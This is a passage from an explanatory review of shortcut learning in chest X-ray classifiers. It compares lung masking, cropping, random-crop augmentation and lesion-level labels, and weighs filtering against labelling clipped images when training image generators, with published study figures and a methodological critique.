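In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, classifiers trained only on the lung region did slightly worse on images from a British hospital, although two of the three did slightly better on international data. The researchers inspected the images, found the lungs intact, and attributed the drop in performance to the absence of annotations and similar shortcuts.

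Lost evidence is the better explanation in a case from RSNA's *Special Report Lays Out Best Practices for Handling Bias in Radiology AI*, a 2022 article from the Radiological Society of North America. A man with pneumonia has a consolidation behind the heart. The segmentation model leaves that area out of the lung mask, so a classifier that receives only the masked image will miss it. A box around both lungs would normally keep the area, because most of the heart lies between them. But if the left lung is missing from the image, a box around the right lung leaves out most of the heart.

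Looser masks reduce the damage. In *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification*, a tight mask lowered one network's AUC for pneumonia from 0.711 to 0.694, and a looser one raised it to 0.709. The loose mask also improved that network's recognition of normal images, from 0.772 to 0.791, but not a second network's. Images of the same patient could appear in both the training and test sets, which may have inflated all these figures, though the comparison between masks should be less affected.

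### The nodule study

In *Debiasing pipeline improves deep learning model generalization*, Horry, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022) tested masking and cropping with classifiers that detect lung nodules, small spots that can be early cancer. They trained the classifiers on the JSRT collection, which has 154 images with a nodule and 93 without. They equalised the brightness of every image, then tried combinations of three steps: masking everything outside the lungs, cropping closely to what remained, and using software to fade out the ribs (rib suppression).

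After each round of training, they discarded the nodule image that the classifiers had most often got wrong, until the two groups were about equal in size. The table shows the average AUC before and after.

| Steps | AUC, no images discarded | Images discarded to reach a stable 0.80 | AUC, groups balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.676 | 15 | 0.935 |
| Rib suppression | 0.704 | 15 | 0.926 |
| Masking | 0.726 | 35 | 0.881 |
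| Masking and rib suppression | 0.749 | 13 | 0.903 |
| Masking and cropping | 0.707 | 25 | 0.910 |
| All three | 0.742 | 10 | 0.905 |

The first column of AUCs is the most informative, because discarding the hardest cases is bound to raise the score. In that column masking helped and cropping did not, but the result for masking and cropping varied by 0.114 between runs, so the difference could easily be noise. Horry and colleagues write that masking alone made the internal results worse, and take this as evidence that the unmasked classifiers had used shortcuts. Masking alone did make the results worse in the other two columns, but not in the first.

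Their main result is 89% accuracy on a second collection, LIDC, with all three steps. Every LIDC image they used came from a patient with lung cancer, so the 89% is the share of cancer patients whom the classifier flagged. A program that flagged everyone would have scored 100%. Without healthy patients, we can't tell whether the classifier had become better at finding nodules or just more likely to report them.

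They also removed four LIDC images because the software found fewer than two lungs or one lung was poorly visible, so the pipeline was never tested on the images where cropping is most likely to fail. The journal version, *Development of Debiasing Technique for Lung Nodule Chest X-ray Datasets* (2023), acknowledges that the method cannot detect nodules behind the heart or diaphragm. Two of the five training images that were hardest for the classifiers had a nodule behind the heart. The mask had probably removed the nodule from these images, and the discarding step then removed the patients, which would have inflated the AUC.

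### Random crops

Random cropping takes the opposite approach and makes clipping common in every diagnosis. Suppose the training program in the worked example clips half of the complete images at random. Clipping then appears in 57% of diseased images and 52% of healthy ones, and its likelihood ratio falls from 3.6 to 1.1. This assumes the classifier can't distinguish artificial clipping from real clipping. Real clipped images may also show a slumped patient or a bedside view, and the classifier could learn to respond to clipping combined with those features.

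Training on random crops has removed a framing shortcut in skin images. In *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024) trained a network to outline skin lesions, which usually sit near the centre of the picture. The network learned to treat the area near the border as background, and missed lesions there. It could recognise the border because such networks surround each image with zeros. When the researchers trained on random crops covering a quarter of each image, accuracy no longer depended on distance from the border. Random crops might also help lung segmentation software.

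Commonly used augmentation is often too mild to do this. *RadPRISM* (2026) shifts its X-rays by at most 2% of the image size, or about 10 of 518 pixels, which would rarely clip a lung. To hide text markers, it also blanks the upper left corner with a probability of 70% and the upper right with 85%, but blanking a patch would seldom hide a cropped lung. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) tested CutOut, which also blanks patches of an image, against artificial cues planted in the training data. On test images where the cue contradicted the label, CutOut raised the score from 0.22 to 0.55 for one kind of square and from 0.16 to 0.71 for another, but left it at zero for a noise pattern.

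Stronger distortions weaken some cues much more than others. When Wang and colleagues rotated X-rays by up to 90 degrees and also sheared, rescaled and warped them, the average AUC for race fell from 0.948 to 0.776, while the AUC for sex fell only from 0.992 to 0.986. The average AUC for medical findings fell from 0.744 to 0.724.

Random crops that remove enough of the image to imitate clipping will sometimes cut off the disease, such as an effusion at the lung base, but keep its label. The classifier then learns to give a moderate probability when the lung base is missing. That is appropriate for an incomplete image, but these examples don't help it learn what an effusion looks like. Developers who know where the disease is can choose crops that keep it in the image, or correct the label when it is cut off.

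### Training on marked lesions

Marking the location of disease in training images can make a classifier less likely to rely on other parts of the image. A comparison of CheXNet and CheXDet supports this. CheXNet learned from labels for whole images, and CheXDet from images with the lesions marked. On outside datasets, CheXDet recognised fractures with AUCs of 0.67 and 0.78, while CheXNet's AUCs were close to chance, at 0.51 and 0.55.

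CheXDet was also far better at locating disease. Its localisation score is roughly the chance that a model rates a real lesion above any false mark on a normal image. For pneumothorax, CheXDet scored 0.87 on images from its own source and 0.55 on ChestX-ray14, compared with 0.13 and 0.04 for CheXNet. CheXNet was not trained to locate disease, so the fracture results are the fairer comparison.

Training on marked lesions should remove one source of the problem when the lesion is outside the frame. An annotator who sees only the clipped image has nothing to mark, so the model is no longer trained to find an effusion in a picture that doesn't show one. But if the image then counts as healthy, the model may learn that clipped images contain less disease, which is the same shortcut in reverse. A third label, "cannot tell", would be safer. Marked lesions also take far more of radiologists' time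 than labels extracted from reports. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* describes a less time-consuming hybrid that learns from both outlines and whole-image labels, but the original problem returns for any image that has only a whole-image label.

### Filtering or labelling for generators

Developers of image generators can remove clipped images from the training set, or keep them and give the model a label that marks them as clipped. A brief search found no experiment comparing the two approaches for chest X-rays, but simple arithmetic suggests that labelling is better.

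Suppose that software finds 90% of clipped images and wrongly flags 5% of complete ones. In a set of 10,000 images with 600 clipped, it flags 540 clipped images and 470 complete ones. Filtering out all 1,010 flagged images leaves 8,990, of which 60 (0.7%) are clipped. Labelling the images instead would mark those 60 as "complete", so a generator that reproduced its training data would still clip about 0.7% of the images when asked for complete ones. Labelling also keeps the 1,010 flagged images, which probably include many of the sickest patients. However, a user who asked this generator for a clipped image would get a complete one nearly half the time, because 470 of the 1,010 images labelled "clipped" are complete.

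Labelling also works only if the label reliably controls the generator's output. The medical-device input that Xing and colleagues added to RadCF worked in only 73% of edits. Filtering avoids this problem and may be the better choice if the training set is large and the excluded patients are not the ones that matter for the task.

X-rays could be given crop labels like SDXL's, which are two numbers recording how much the developers cut from each image. For X-rays, the labels have to come from measuring the lungs, ideally with a separate distance for each side of the image. Under SDXL's method, an X-ray that the hospital clipped would be labelled zero for both numbers, so a user who asked for an uncropped image would get clipped lungs about as often as the hospital produced them. Trimming the generated images, as Peng and colleagues did, can remove excess anatomy but can't add a lung that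 the generator left out.
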